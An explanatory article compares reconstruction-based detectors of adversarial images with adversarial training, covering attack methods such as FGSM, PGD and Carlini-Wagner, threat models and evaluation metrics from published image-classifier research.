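# Detecting adversarial examples by reconstruction compared with adversarial training

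## Adversarial examples, the two defences and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The two broad defences are adding a detector, which rejects inputs that look tampered with, and adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples so that it labels altered inputs correctly. Most of the confusion in comparing the two defences arises because papers on them report different quantities and assume attackers who know different amounts.

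### A panda and a budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every number in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it a tiny fixed amount in that direction. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The fixed amount was 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an 8-bit image and is too small a change for people to see.

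Their explanation starts with one unit of a network, which multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For the same ε and m, this increase grows with the number of inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 input numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why an attacker has to compute the change.

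The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on the size of the change. A value of ε is meaningful only alongside a norm, the rule for measuring that size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the two norms relevant here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input number. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

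A common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8 in either direction. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. On the 0-to-1 scale that many papers use, the same budget is about 0.031. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write it as ε = 8 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

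An ℓ2 limit allows larger changes to individual pixels if fewer pixels are changed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Changing only one pixel from pure black to pure white gives almost the same distance (√3, or about 1.73), but an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would rule it out. Results under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable.

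A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) describes a detector for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, whose designers claimed robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Mądry and colleagues similarly note that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half the pixel range can turn any image uniformly grey.

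### The attacks that recur

Most of these attacks rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's loss (its measure of error) changes with each input number.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the attack used in the panda example. It computes x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and so uses the whole ℓ∞ budget ε in one step. FGSM takes little computation, but on its own it is a weak test of a defence.

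The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it clips the image to keep it within the budget. In their experiments, each step changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and their rule for choosing the number of steps gives ten steps for a budget of 8.

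Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues used it, runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many such points. They restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The software library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) treats BIM as ℓ∞ PGD without the random start, so testing against both adds little to testing against one.

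The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, rather than working within a fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty that shrinks as the wrong label's score overtakes the others. A parameter κ sets how far ahead that score must get before the penalty stops falling. Carlini and Wagner used high values of κ to make confident mistakes that carry over to other models. Since the attack has no built-in limit on the size of the change, a CW success rate near 100% shows that adversarial examples exist somewhere nearby, but not how far away they are.

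AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is a set of different attacks that need no hand-tuning, and an image counts as robust only if they all fail. One of the attacks, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD, and Tramèr used it to measure the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. By default, AutoAttack tries to change the predicted label but does not try to evade a separate detector.

### Two promises

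Tramèr defines what each defence must achieve. For a clean image x with true label y, a robust classifier must return y for every image within distance ε of x, including x itself. Adversarial training is meant to produce such a classifier.

A detector adds one more output, "reject". It must accept the clean image x and label it y, and it must either reject or correctly label every altered version within the budget. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A reconstruction detector rebuilds the input from the classifier's features and rejects it when the copy doesn't match.

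Detecting an adversarial image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector can reject an image without knowing what it shows. However, Tramèr found detection nearly as hard as classification. Someone must also deal with the rejected image. A bank's cheque reader can pass it to a clerk, but a car at speed has nobody to pass it to, so a defence that always returns a label may be more useful there.

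### What the attacker may know

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested a reconstruction detector in four settings. Their main model was a capsule network, whose units output vectors rather than single numbers. A white-box attacker has the target model's architecture, weights and gradients. A transfer attacker computes the attack on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. Either attacker may or may not take the detector into account, which gives the four settings.

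| Setting | Model used to compute the attack | Attacker's goal | Attack in Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence-unaware white-box | The target | A wrong label | PGD on the target |
| Defence-aware white-box | The target and its detector | A wrong label that the detector accepts | Reconstructive PGD (R-PGD) on the target |
| Transfer from an unaware substitute | A substitute classifier | A wrong label | PGD on a retrained copy |
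| Transfer from a defence-aware substitute | A substitute with its own detector | A wrong label that the detector accepts | R-PGD on a retrained copy |

R-PGD alternates between two kinds of step, one that pushes the classifier towards a mistake and one that lowers the reconstruction error.

The term "white-box" covers both of the first two rows, so readers of detection papers can confuse them. Qin and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone with full access to the model and its parameters, but their first white-box results come from standard FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW attacks on the classifier alone. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD produced a wrong label for 99% of images, but to the nearest whole percent, none of those mistakes got past the capsule network's detector. They then ran R-PGD with the same access and budget, changing only the attacker's goal, which was now to evade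 the detector as well as fool the classifier. R-PGD produced wrong labels for 88.1% of images, and 37.9% of images were both mislabelled and undetected.

Qin and colleagues deserve credit for reporting both results. Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors and found that the vast majority were published without a test against an attacker who adapts to the defence. A quick way to classify an attack is to look at the formula it optimises. If the formula doesn't include the detector's score, the attack belongs in a defence-unaware row, even if the table lists it under a different heading.

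This gap doesn't arise with adversarial training, because the classifier is the defence and anyone who follows its gradients is already attacking the defence. A white-box result for an adversarially trained classifier should therefore be compared with a detector's result against a defence-aware attack. Comparing it with the detector's result against an unaware attack makes the detector look stronger than it is.

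The term "black-box" is used just as loosely. The black-box attacker in Qin and colleagues' paper knows the target's architecture but not its weights, and trains a copy. Mądry and colleagues used three kinds of substitute against their adversarially trained networks: an independent copy with the same adversarial training, a copy trained only on ordinary images, and a network with a different architecture. The first corresponds to a defence-aware substitute and the second to an unaware one. A transfer result is hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of substitute it used.

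### Four numbers, and one to distrust

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker gets the wrong label. The undetected rate is the share that get the wrong label and also pass the detector. For N attacked images x′ with true labels y, a classifier f, and a detector that flags an input when its reconstruction distance d exceeds a threshold θ, Qin and colleagues compute:

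- success rate = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y) / N
- undetected rate = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y and d(x′) ≤ θ) / N

The success rate and the undetected rate are both measured over all attacked images, so the undetected rate can never exceed the success rate. Both also include images that the classifier would mislabel even without an attack. The capsule network mislabels 10.7% of clean images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and most of these errors count in the attacker's favour without any effort.

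The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. An undetected rate is informative only alongside the FPR, because a stricter threshold lowers the undetected rate and raises the FPR. Qin and colleagues held the FPR at 5% on their validation images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so people run the strongest attack they have, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy that a better attack can lower. For example, Mądry and colleagues tested one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and measured an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts.

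Detection papers often headline the true positive rate, the share of attacks detected. This number can be misleading because its denominator can include failed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, call every image they generate "adversarial", though they warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label. Many such images never fooled a classifier, and letting them through does no harm.

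Qin and colleagues found that untargeted FGSM against the capsule network on MNIST succeeded on 11% of images. Out of 100 attacked images, then, the network mislabels 11 and labels 89 correctly. A detector that flagged only those 11 would catch just 11% of the attacks but let no errors through, while one that flagged only the other 89 would catch 89% of the attacks and miss every error.

The undetected rate fixes this, but it can be low even for a poor detector if the attack is weak. On SVHN, FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded on 22% of images and went undetected on 20%, while PGD succeeded on 84% and went undetected on 46%. The detector missed about nine in ten of FGSM's successes and a little over half of PGD's, so it did worse against FGSM despite the lower undetected rate. Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate separates the detector's performance from the classifier's.

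### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "gibbon". Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, so a defence generally looks better when tested against targeted attacks. With CW on MNIST, for example, the capsule network's undetected rate was 2% for targeted attacks and 19% for untargeted ones.

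Results also depend on how the tester picks the target. Qin and colleagues drew it at random from the wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner also tried every wrong label and reported the easiest and hardest cases separately; the easiest comes close to an untargeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues offer a variant that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which is about the hardest possible target. They present it as a separate method from BIM, but *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes it as BIM's original form, so readers may need to check the settings behind a result labelled only "BIM" before comparing it with another.

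## Detecting attacks by reconstructing the input

A reconstruction detector reconstructs an image from a short list of numbers. The designs below differ mainly in where that list comes from, and each works only if a particular assumption about adversarial examples holds.

### Rebuilding the picture from the predicted class

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) described a detector that reconstructs the input using only the features of the predicted class. Qin and colleagues tested the same design more thoroughly a year later.

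The classifier is a capsule network, whose last layer has one capsule for each class. The length of a capsule's output vector shows how strongly the class is present, and its direction describes how this example looks, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. The numbers in the vector are called pose parameters. In 2017 the same three researchers added a small network that redraws the input from the pose parameters, because training the two networks together made the classifier more accurate. *DARCCC* keeps running this second network after training and uses it as a detector.

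For an input picture x, the procedure has five steps:

1. The capsule network computes the pose parameters v for every class and predicts a class, f(x).
2. The detector sets all the pose parameters to zero except those of the predicted class. This step is called masking.
3. The reconstruction network turns the masked list into an image, r(v_f(x)). It has two hidden layers, with 512 and 1,024 units, and an output layer with one number for each value in the picture.
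4. The detector computes the ℓ2 distance between the copy and the input, d(x) = ‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖₂.
5. If d(x) exceeds a threshold θ, the detector flags the picture. Both papers set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances on clean validation images, which gives the 5% FPR.

During training, the reconstruction network learns to reconstruct each picture from the capsule of its correct class. If an attacker alters a picture of a 6 so that the classifier labels it 1, the detector uses the "1" capsule and produces something that looks like a 1, which is very different from the picture of a 6. Frosst and colleagues show this happening with real digits. Qin and colleagues also found that, for clean MNIST digits, reconstructions from the correct capsule were much closer to the input than those from the other capsules.

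The design therefore assumes that a picture that still looks like a 6 can't be redrawn well from a description of a 1. Both papers stress that it doesn't assume adversarial examples are unusual pictures in general, because other researchers had argued that they can lie within the ordinary distribution of images. A detector that only looks for unusual pictures might miss those examples.

The procedure does not require capsules. Qin and colleagues built two versions on ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small filters across it. In CNN+CR, where CR stands for "conditional reconstruction", they divided the last hidden layer into one group of units per class. The sum of each group is the score for its class. The groups take the place of the pose parameters, so the detector can mask every group except the predicted one. CNN+R has no groups or masking, so the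 reconstruction network receives the whole layer, including features that point to other classes.

Comparing CNN+CR with CNN+R shows the effect of class conditioning. All three models had the same number of parameters and trained for the same number of epochs. Their error rates on clean images were also close, at 0.6–0.7% on MNIST, 9.3–9.6% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 9.3–10.7% on SVHN.

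### Results when the attacker ignores the detector

The table gives Qin and colleagues' 2019 results for untargeted white-box attacks on the classifier alone. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the undetected rate, in per cent, at an FPR of 5%. The ℓ∞ budget for FGSM and PGD was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets. 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the budget commonly used on CIFAR-10. CW has no fixed budget.

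| Dataset | Model | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule network | 11/0 | 99/0 | 100/19 |
| MNIST | CNN+CR | 85/0 | 100/0 | 100/28 |
| MNIST | CNN+R | 64/0 | 100/0 | 100/63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule network | 35/29 | 87/51 | 100/68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+CR | 74/33 | 100/24 | 100/72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+R | 62/48 | 100/34 | 100/87 |
| SVHN | Capsule network | 74/67 | 99/68 | 100/94 |
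| SVHN | CNN+CR | 87/82 | 100/89 | 100/90 |
| SVHN | CNN+R | 88/82 | 100/92 | 100/95 |

On MNIST, the detectors caught essentially every PGD attack. On SVHN, PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of images and also got past its detector on 68%, even though the attack wasn't designed to avoid detection.

Qin and colleagues blame the detector's use of ℓ2 distance as a stand-in for visual similarity, which they argue works less well for colour images with more values. For example, brightening an entire SVHN image by 10 of the 255 levels moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 2.2, although few people would notice the change. Altering 20 pixels by 30% of the full range moves it about 2.3, and that could add a stroke to a digit. If clean photographs reconstruct imprecisely, the threshold has to be high enough to accept most of them, and many attacks then fall below it too.

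Frosst and colleagues warned in 2018 that the method would need a better similarity measure for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Qin and colleagues add that ImageNet pictures contain much besides the labeled object, and that trying to redraw the whole scene from the features of one class "seems misguided".

The perfect MNIST scores may be due in large part to the noise the attack adds. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a change of 0.3 to each gives an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.4. A network that reconstructs the image from a short list of numbers can't easily reproduce that noise, so much of it ends up in d(x), whatever label the classifier gives. Two findings fit this explanation. CNN+R caught all the PGD attacks on MNIST without any class conditioning, and Frosst and colleagues found that their detectors flagged perturbed images whether or not the label had changed.

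CW keeps its changes small, so it leaves less noise to detect. On MNIST it got past CNN+R on 63% of images, CNN+CR on 28% and the capsule network on 19%. Class conditioning clearly helped there, but its benefit was inconsistent elsewhere. On SVHN, untargeted PGD went undetected on 89% of images with conditioning and 92% without, while targeted PGD went undetected on 90% with and 86% without.

The capsule network didn't always perform best either. On Fashion-MNIST, untargeted PGD got past its detector on 51% of images, compared with 24% for CNN+CR and 34% for CNN+R. The capsule network was harder to fool, but its detector missed a much larger share of the attacks that did fool it.

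The detector worked better on accidental damage than on attacks. Qin and colleagues tested it on Corrupted MNIST, which applies blur, fog, rotation and similar changes to the digits. The capsule network mislabelled 92% of images with altered contrast, but its detector caught essentially all of those errors. CNN+R mislabelled 73.4% of the same images and let 49.4% through undetected. Across all 17 corruptions, the capsule network's undetected rate was at most 4.1%. The design is therefore a plausible monitor for simple images that arrive damaged, even where it detects attacks poorly.

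### Three tests instead of one

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) changed both the capsule network and the detector. They added capsules to the network to represent the background. The last layer of their SVHN model has 25 capsules of four numbers each, with ten for the digits and 15 for everything else in the picture. The reconstruction network receives the predicted class's capsule together with all the background capsules, so it no longer has to reconstruct the background from the digit's capsule alone.

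They then combined three tests, where r(v_j) is the copy drawn from the capsule for class j:

- The global threshold detector is the original test. It flags x if ‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖₂ > θ.
- The local best detector draws one copy per class and flags x if the predicted class doesn't give the closest one, that is, if argmin_j ‖r(v_j) − x‖₂ ≠ f(x).
- The cycle-consistency detector feeds the copy back into the classifier and flags x if the label changes, that is, if f(r(v_f(x))) ≠ f(x).

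The system rejects a picture if any one of the tests flags it.

The local best detector relies on the assumption that the true class will often give a better copy of an attacked picture than the predicted class does. Because it compares copies of the same picture, it doesn't flag a picture just for being hard to draw. The cycle-consistency detector relies on the assumption that the redrawn copy won't fool the classifier in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, PGD makes the classifier label a 4 as a 3, but the copy drawn from the "3" capsule is blurry and still looks more like a 4. The classifier labels the copy 4, and the detector flags the picture because the two labels disagree.

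The cycle-consistency test needs its own training. Without it, the test flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, because the classifier often gave a different label to the copy of a perfectly ordinary picture. Qin and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises the network when the copy and the original get different labels:

ℓ_cyc = ℓ_net(f(r(v_f(x))), f(x))

Here ℓ_net is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. They multiplied the term by only 0.0005 before adding it to the rest of the loss. The finished models correctly labelled 96.5% of clean SVHN images and 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

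They tested the combination against targeted white-box attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, PGD succeeded on 96.0% of images but went undetected on fewer than 10% at a low FPR. The 2019 detector let through 46% under targeted PGD, but at a larger budget, so not all of the improvement comes from the new tests. On CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded on 49.3% of images and went undetected on about 22% at the lowest FPR they plotted, so nearly half of the successful attacks went undetected.

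CW was the hardest standard attack for the 2019 detector, but it did worse than PGD against the new one. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 78.0% of images and went undetected on only 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 5%. This is probably because reconstructing the image easily removes CW's very small changes. A test that compares labels can detect this even when the pixel distance is tiny.

### A separate autoencoder

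Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, earlier put the whole defence outside the classifier. They used autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input to their output through a simpler internal description. They trained the autoencoders only on clean images, so MagNet doesn't need examples of attacks. It also leaves the classifier unchanged, so it is easier to add to an existing system than any of the capsule designs.

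MagNet's assumption is about unusual pictures. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Researchers often describe that part as a manifold, a thin curved surface within a much larger space. Meng and Chen assume that adversarial examples lie off the surface, and that an autoencoder trained on natural pictures will copy them badly. The reconstruction error estimates how far off the surface an input is:

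E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖_p

Here ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x. The experiments used p = 1, which adds up the absolute differences, and p = 2, which gives more weight to large ones.

A small attack may leave only a small error, so they added a second kind of detector. It gives the classifier both the input and the copy and compares the two sets of class probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

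JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two match. A very confident classifier can give almost 100% to the same class for both the input and its reconstruction, which hides any difference. To make the difference visible, Meng and Chen divided the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

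MagNet also has a reformer, which replaces each picture that passes the detectors with an autoencoder's copy before it reaches the classifier. Meng and Chen expected the copy to lie closer to the natural surface, with some of the attack removed. When they varied the confidence setting κ of the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer fixed most of the low-confidence attacks and the detectors caught most of the high-confidence ones. Protection was lower at intermediate confidence but stayed above 80%.

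The main MagNet results are for attackers who know the classifier but not MagNet. An image counts as safe if MagNet either flags it or labels it correctly, so the undetected rate is 100% minus the percentage of safe images. On CIFAR-10, MagNet kept 93.7% of images safe from the ℓ2 version of CW, an undetected rate of 6.3%. Its worst result on CIFAR-10 was 76.3%, against an iterative attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8% with MagNet.

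The MNIST results are less impressive than they look. MagNet scored above 99% against nine of the ten attacks, but the ℓ∞ budgets for FGSM and the iterative attack were only 0.005 and 0.01, whereas Qin and colleagues used 0.3. At a budget of 0.005, the classifier labelled 96.8% of the FGSM images correctly with no defence.

Meng and Chen acknowledged that MagNet is vulnerable to attackers who know its autoencoder. When they computed CW attacks through the reformer's autoencoder, accuracy fell to about zero. They suggested training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each use, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. This is roughly the expected result, since the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and otherwise fails more than 90% of the time. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet later that year.

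### Points that rebuild too well

A more basic problem with MagNet's assumption is that an autoencoder can copy an input perfectly even when the input is nothing like its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show this in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*.

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d directions in which the data vary most and keeps only each point's position along those directions. The directions form the columns of a matrix V. They are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV = I, the identity matrix. For data centred on zero, PCA encodes a point x, written as a row, as xV and decodes xV to xVVᵀ.

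Now choose any list of d numbers, c, and let a = cVᵀ. The copy of a is:

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The copy is exact, so the reconstruction error is zero. The numbers in c can be arbitrarily large, so a can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The same holds for a fully trained linear autoencoder, which uses the same directions as PCA.

The same algebra applies to small changes, which matters because adversarial examples are close to clean pictures and a proof about distant points doesn't show that they escape detection. If an attacker adds δ = cVᵀ to a clean picture x, the error (x + δ) − (x + δ)VVᵀ still equals x − xVVᵀ. A linear autoencoder therefore can't detect any change that lies along the directions it keeps. Only an attacker who knows about the detector would have a reason to stick to those directions.

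Real autoencoders are nonlinear, but many are close to linear in some regions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative and pass a positive sum through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that far enough from the training data, these units stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. In their two-dimensional tests, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed some points far outside the data more accurately than many ordinary points. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, had less of this problem, but they reconstructed points in a band between two separate clusters of data with low error.

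The problem also occurred with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 that compressed each image to two numbers. They decoded a point in that two-number space away from the training digits. The resulting image shared some features with the digits but didn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. A detector based on reconstruction error would have ranked this image as more normal than every training digit.

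Bouman and Heskes found such points only with some choices of digits and random starting weights, and the points sometimes disappeared in one round of training and came back in the next. For anyone building a detector, this is almost worse than a consistent failure, because an autoencoder can do well on a test set and still have the problem. They recommend searching for these points before relying on the detector, and suggest using projected gradient descent to do so for larger networks.

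Their experiments don't cover class-conditional detectors, which assume that a wrong label produces a wrong copy. The SVHN results show that this assumption can fail too, but they don't show that it fails for the same reason.

### Training on mismatched features

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already tried to fix a version of this problem. They argued that ordinary autoencoders generalise too well, so one that copes with small harmless changes to a picture may reproduce small malicious ones just as faithfully. They therefore trained the network on examples of mismatches, still without using any real attacks.

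The method splits each picture into two descriptions. The class features, c, are the raw class scores from the protected classifier. The semantic features, s, come from a new encoder and describe the rest of the picture's appearance. A decoder combines c and s into a copy of the picture. The design assumes that an attack must change c a lot to change the label, but leaves s almost unchanged.

Training uses two kinds of pair. When s and c come from the same picture, the decoder learns to reproduce it, including when the researchers add random noise. When s comes from picture i and c from a different picture j, the decoder produces what they call a counterexample, x′_ij. The loss then pushes it away from the proper copy, x′_i:

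max(0, m − ‖x′_ij − x′_i‖₂)

The term falls to zero once the two copies are at least m apart, so there's no reward for making the counterexample any more different. Zhang and colleagues set this margin at 0.5 for the two greyscale datasets and 0.35 for CIFAR-10. They also trained a discriminator, a network that classifies pictures as decoded or real, to keep the copies realistic. At test time, an attacked picture should supply mismatched features, which should produce a poor copy and a score above the threshold.

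They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, against attacks that didn't take the defence into account, their detector scored 0.995 to 0.999 on CIFAR-10, 0.937 to 0.998 on MNIST, and 0.888 to 0.991 on Fashion-MNIST.

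For comparison, they built a detector modelled on MagNet's pixel-error test, without its probability test or reformer. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 0.44 and 0.66, with 0.50 against CW. On MNIST it scored 0.07 against FGSM, meaning that attacked digits nearly always had a lower reconstruction error than clean ones, the reverse of what MagNet's test relies on. The autoencoder in this test described each input with only four numbers, so the result may not carry over to a larger one.

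The AUC can't be converted into an undetected rate because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would reject half of all clean pictures, and, like the true positive rate, it counts failed attacks. Under Zhang and colleagues' weakest CIFAR-10 attack, for example, the classifier still labelled 74.4% of the attacked images correctly. Their ℓ∞ budget for PGD on CIFAR-10 was only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. The scores are good evidence that mismatched training improves on a plain autoencoder, but they can't be compared with the results in the table above.

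### Detectors for vision transformers

All of these designs were made for convolutional or capsule networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to determine how strongly each patch should influence the others. An extra element, the CLS token, gathers information from all the patches, and the network bases its final label on this token.

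The detector in *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) first rebuilds the picture with a masked autoencoder, which hides random patches and fills them in from the visible ones. The vision transformer then processes both the original picture and the rebuilt one. At a chosen layer, ViTGuard measures the ℓ2 distance between the two attention maps, which record how the patches influence each other, and between the two CLS tokens. Sun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each distance, at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

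ViTGuard works only if hidden patches of a clean picture can be predicted from their surroundings and an attack disturbs the network's internal features in ways the rebuilt picture won't reproduce. It still uses ℓ2 distance, but between features rather than pixels. This avoids part of the problem that Qin and colleagues ran into on SVHN, because a slight change in brightness may affect the features much less than the raw pixel values.

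Sun and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. Two were patch attacks, which make unlimited changes to a small area, usually under 3% of the pixels. They report that the better of their two detectors reached AUC scores at or close to 1. These attacks were again not designed to evade the detector, but Sun and colleagues separately tested one that was.

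*MedFedPure* (2025) describes a defence for medical images that returns to comparing pixels. It uses a masked autoencoder, averages the reconstruction error over all patches, and sends the images with the largest errors to a second network for cleaning, much as MagNet used its reformer. Like MagNet, it assumes that adversarial inputs usually lie off the natural surface and so reconstruct badly. Given what Bouman and Heskes found, anyone adopting the defence has reason to search its autoencoder for points that it reconstructs too well.

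*MedFedPure* ranks pictures by reconstruction error and flags a fixed percentage from the top, however many have been altered. If that percentage is 10 and nobody is attacking, it still sends a tenth of the clean pictures for cleaning. If someone has altered half the pictures, it misses at least four fifths of the altered ones, even if the ranking is perfect.

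## Detecting attacks with an auxiliary head on hidden features

An attack can alter each pixel value by 8/255 or less and still change the classifier's label, so the small difference in the input must become a large one somewhere before the output. Designers can look for this large difference in the hidden features, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The usual tool is an auxiliary head, a small network attached to the classifier's hidden layers for a task other than classification.

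Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how such differences grow. Write z_k(x) for the features of picture x at layer k, and D_k for how many numbers they contain. For a clean picture x and an altered version x′, the difference at layer k and its growth to the next layer are:

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖₂² / D_k

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

They first computed A_k for harmless changes (random crops, flips and noise) and set a limit for each layer at the mean plus three standard deviations. They then ran FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack on four convolutional networks and three datasets. On average, 87.5% of the attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. The largest A_k made up 70% of the total, so most of the growth tended to happen at a single layer. PGD images exceeded a limit most often, at 99.9%, compared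 with about 76% for CW.

This measurement needs the clean original, which nobody has when a suspicious picture arrives. A working detector needs something to stand in for it.

### Learning from known attacks

One option is to train the detector on known attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached small classifiers, called detector subnetworks, to a network's intermediate layers and trained them this way to tell attacked pictures from clean ones.

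A detector trained this way learns to recognize its training attacks and may miss others. In results that Yun and colleagues compiled for a later detector, the Latent Neighborhood Graph (2021), the AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0.914 when PGD was among the training attacks and 0.631 when it wasn't. The AUC against AutoAttack fell from 0.840 to 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The drop was small only for FGSM, from 0.999 to 0.985.

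A designer can avoid this dependence by training the detector only on clean images, as Meng and Chen did with MagNet. Every attack is then new to the detector, so a good result against one can't come from memorising it.

### Pulling the classes apart

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) takes this approach with U-CAN, which adds contrastive auxiliary networks to an already trained classifier. Contrastive training pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. If clean pictures of cats form a tight cluster far from those of dogs, a picture that an attacker has altered to move it from one cluster toward the other should stand out. In ordinary hidden features, the classes are often too mixed together for this to work.

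U-CAN leaves the classifier's weights alone and attaches a small block to each of 12 to 16 layers. A block shrinks the layer's features to a short list of numbers and scales the list to length one, which makes it a point on a sphere. The block also learns a centre on the sphere for each class. Its training loss, ArcFace, comes from face recognition and depends on the angle θ_j between the picture's point and the centre of class j:

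L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·cos θ_j)) ]

Here y is the correct class. The margin m makes the point count as further from its own centre than it really is, so training keeps pulling it inwards even once it is closest to the right centre. The scale s sharpens the contrast between classes. (Mizrahi and colleagues print s outside the exponentials, where it would cancel. The formula above is the usual one.)

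After training, they discarded the earlier layers, where the clean classes separated less well, and passed the remaining points to an existing detector. Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) was the better of the two detectors they tried. It puts extra classifiers on several layers and rejects a picture when the classifiers' outputs are inconsistent. They call the method unsupervised because it trains without attacked pictures, but it needs class labels for the clean ones.

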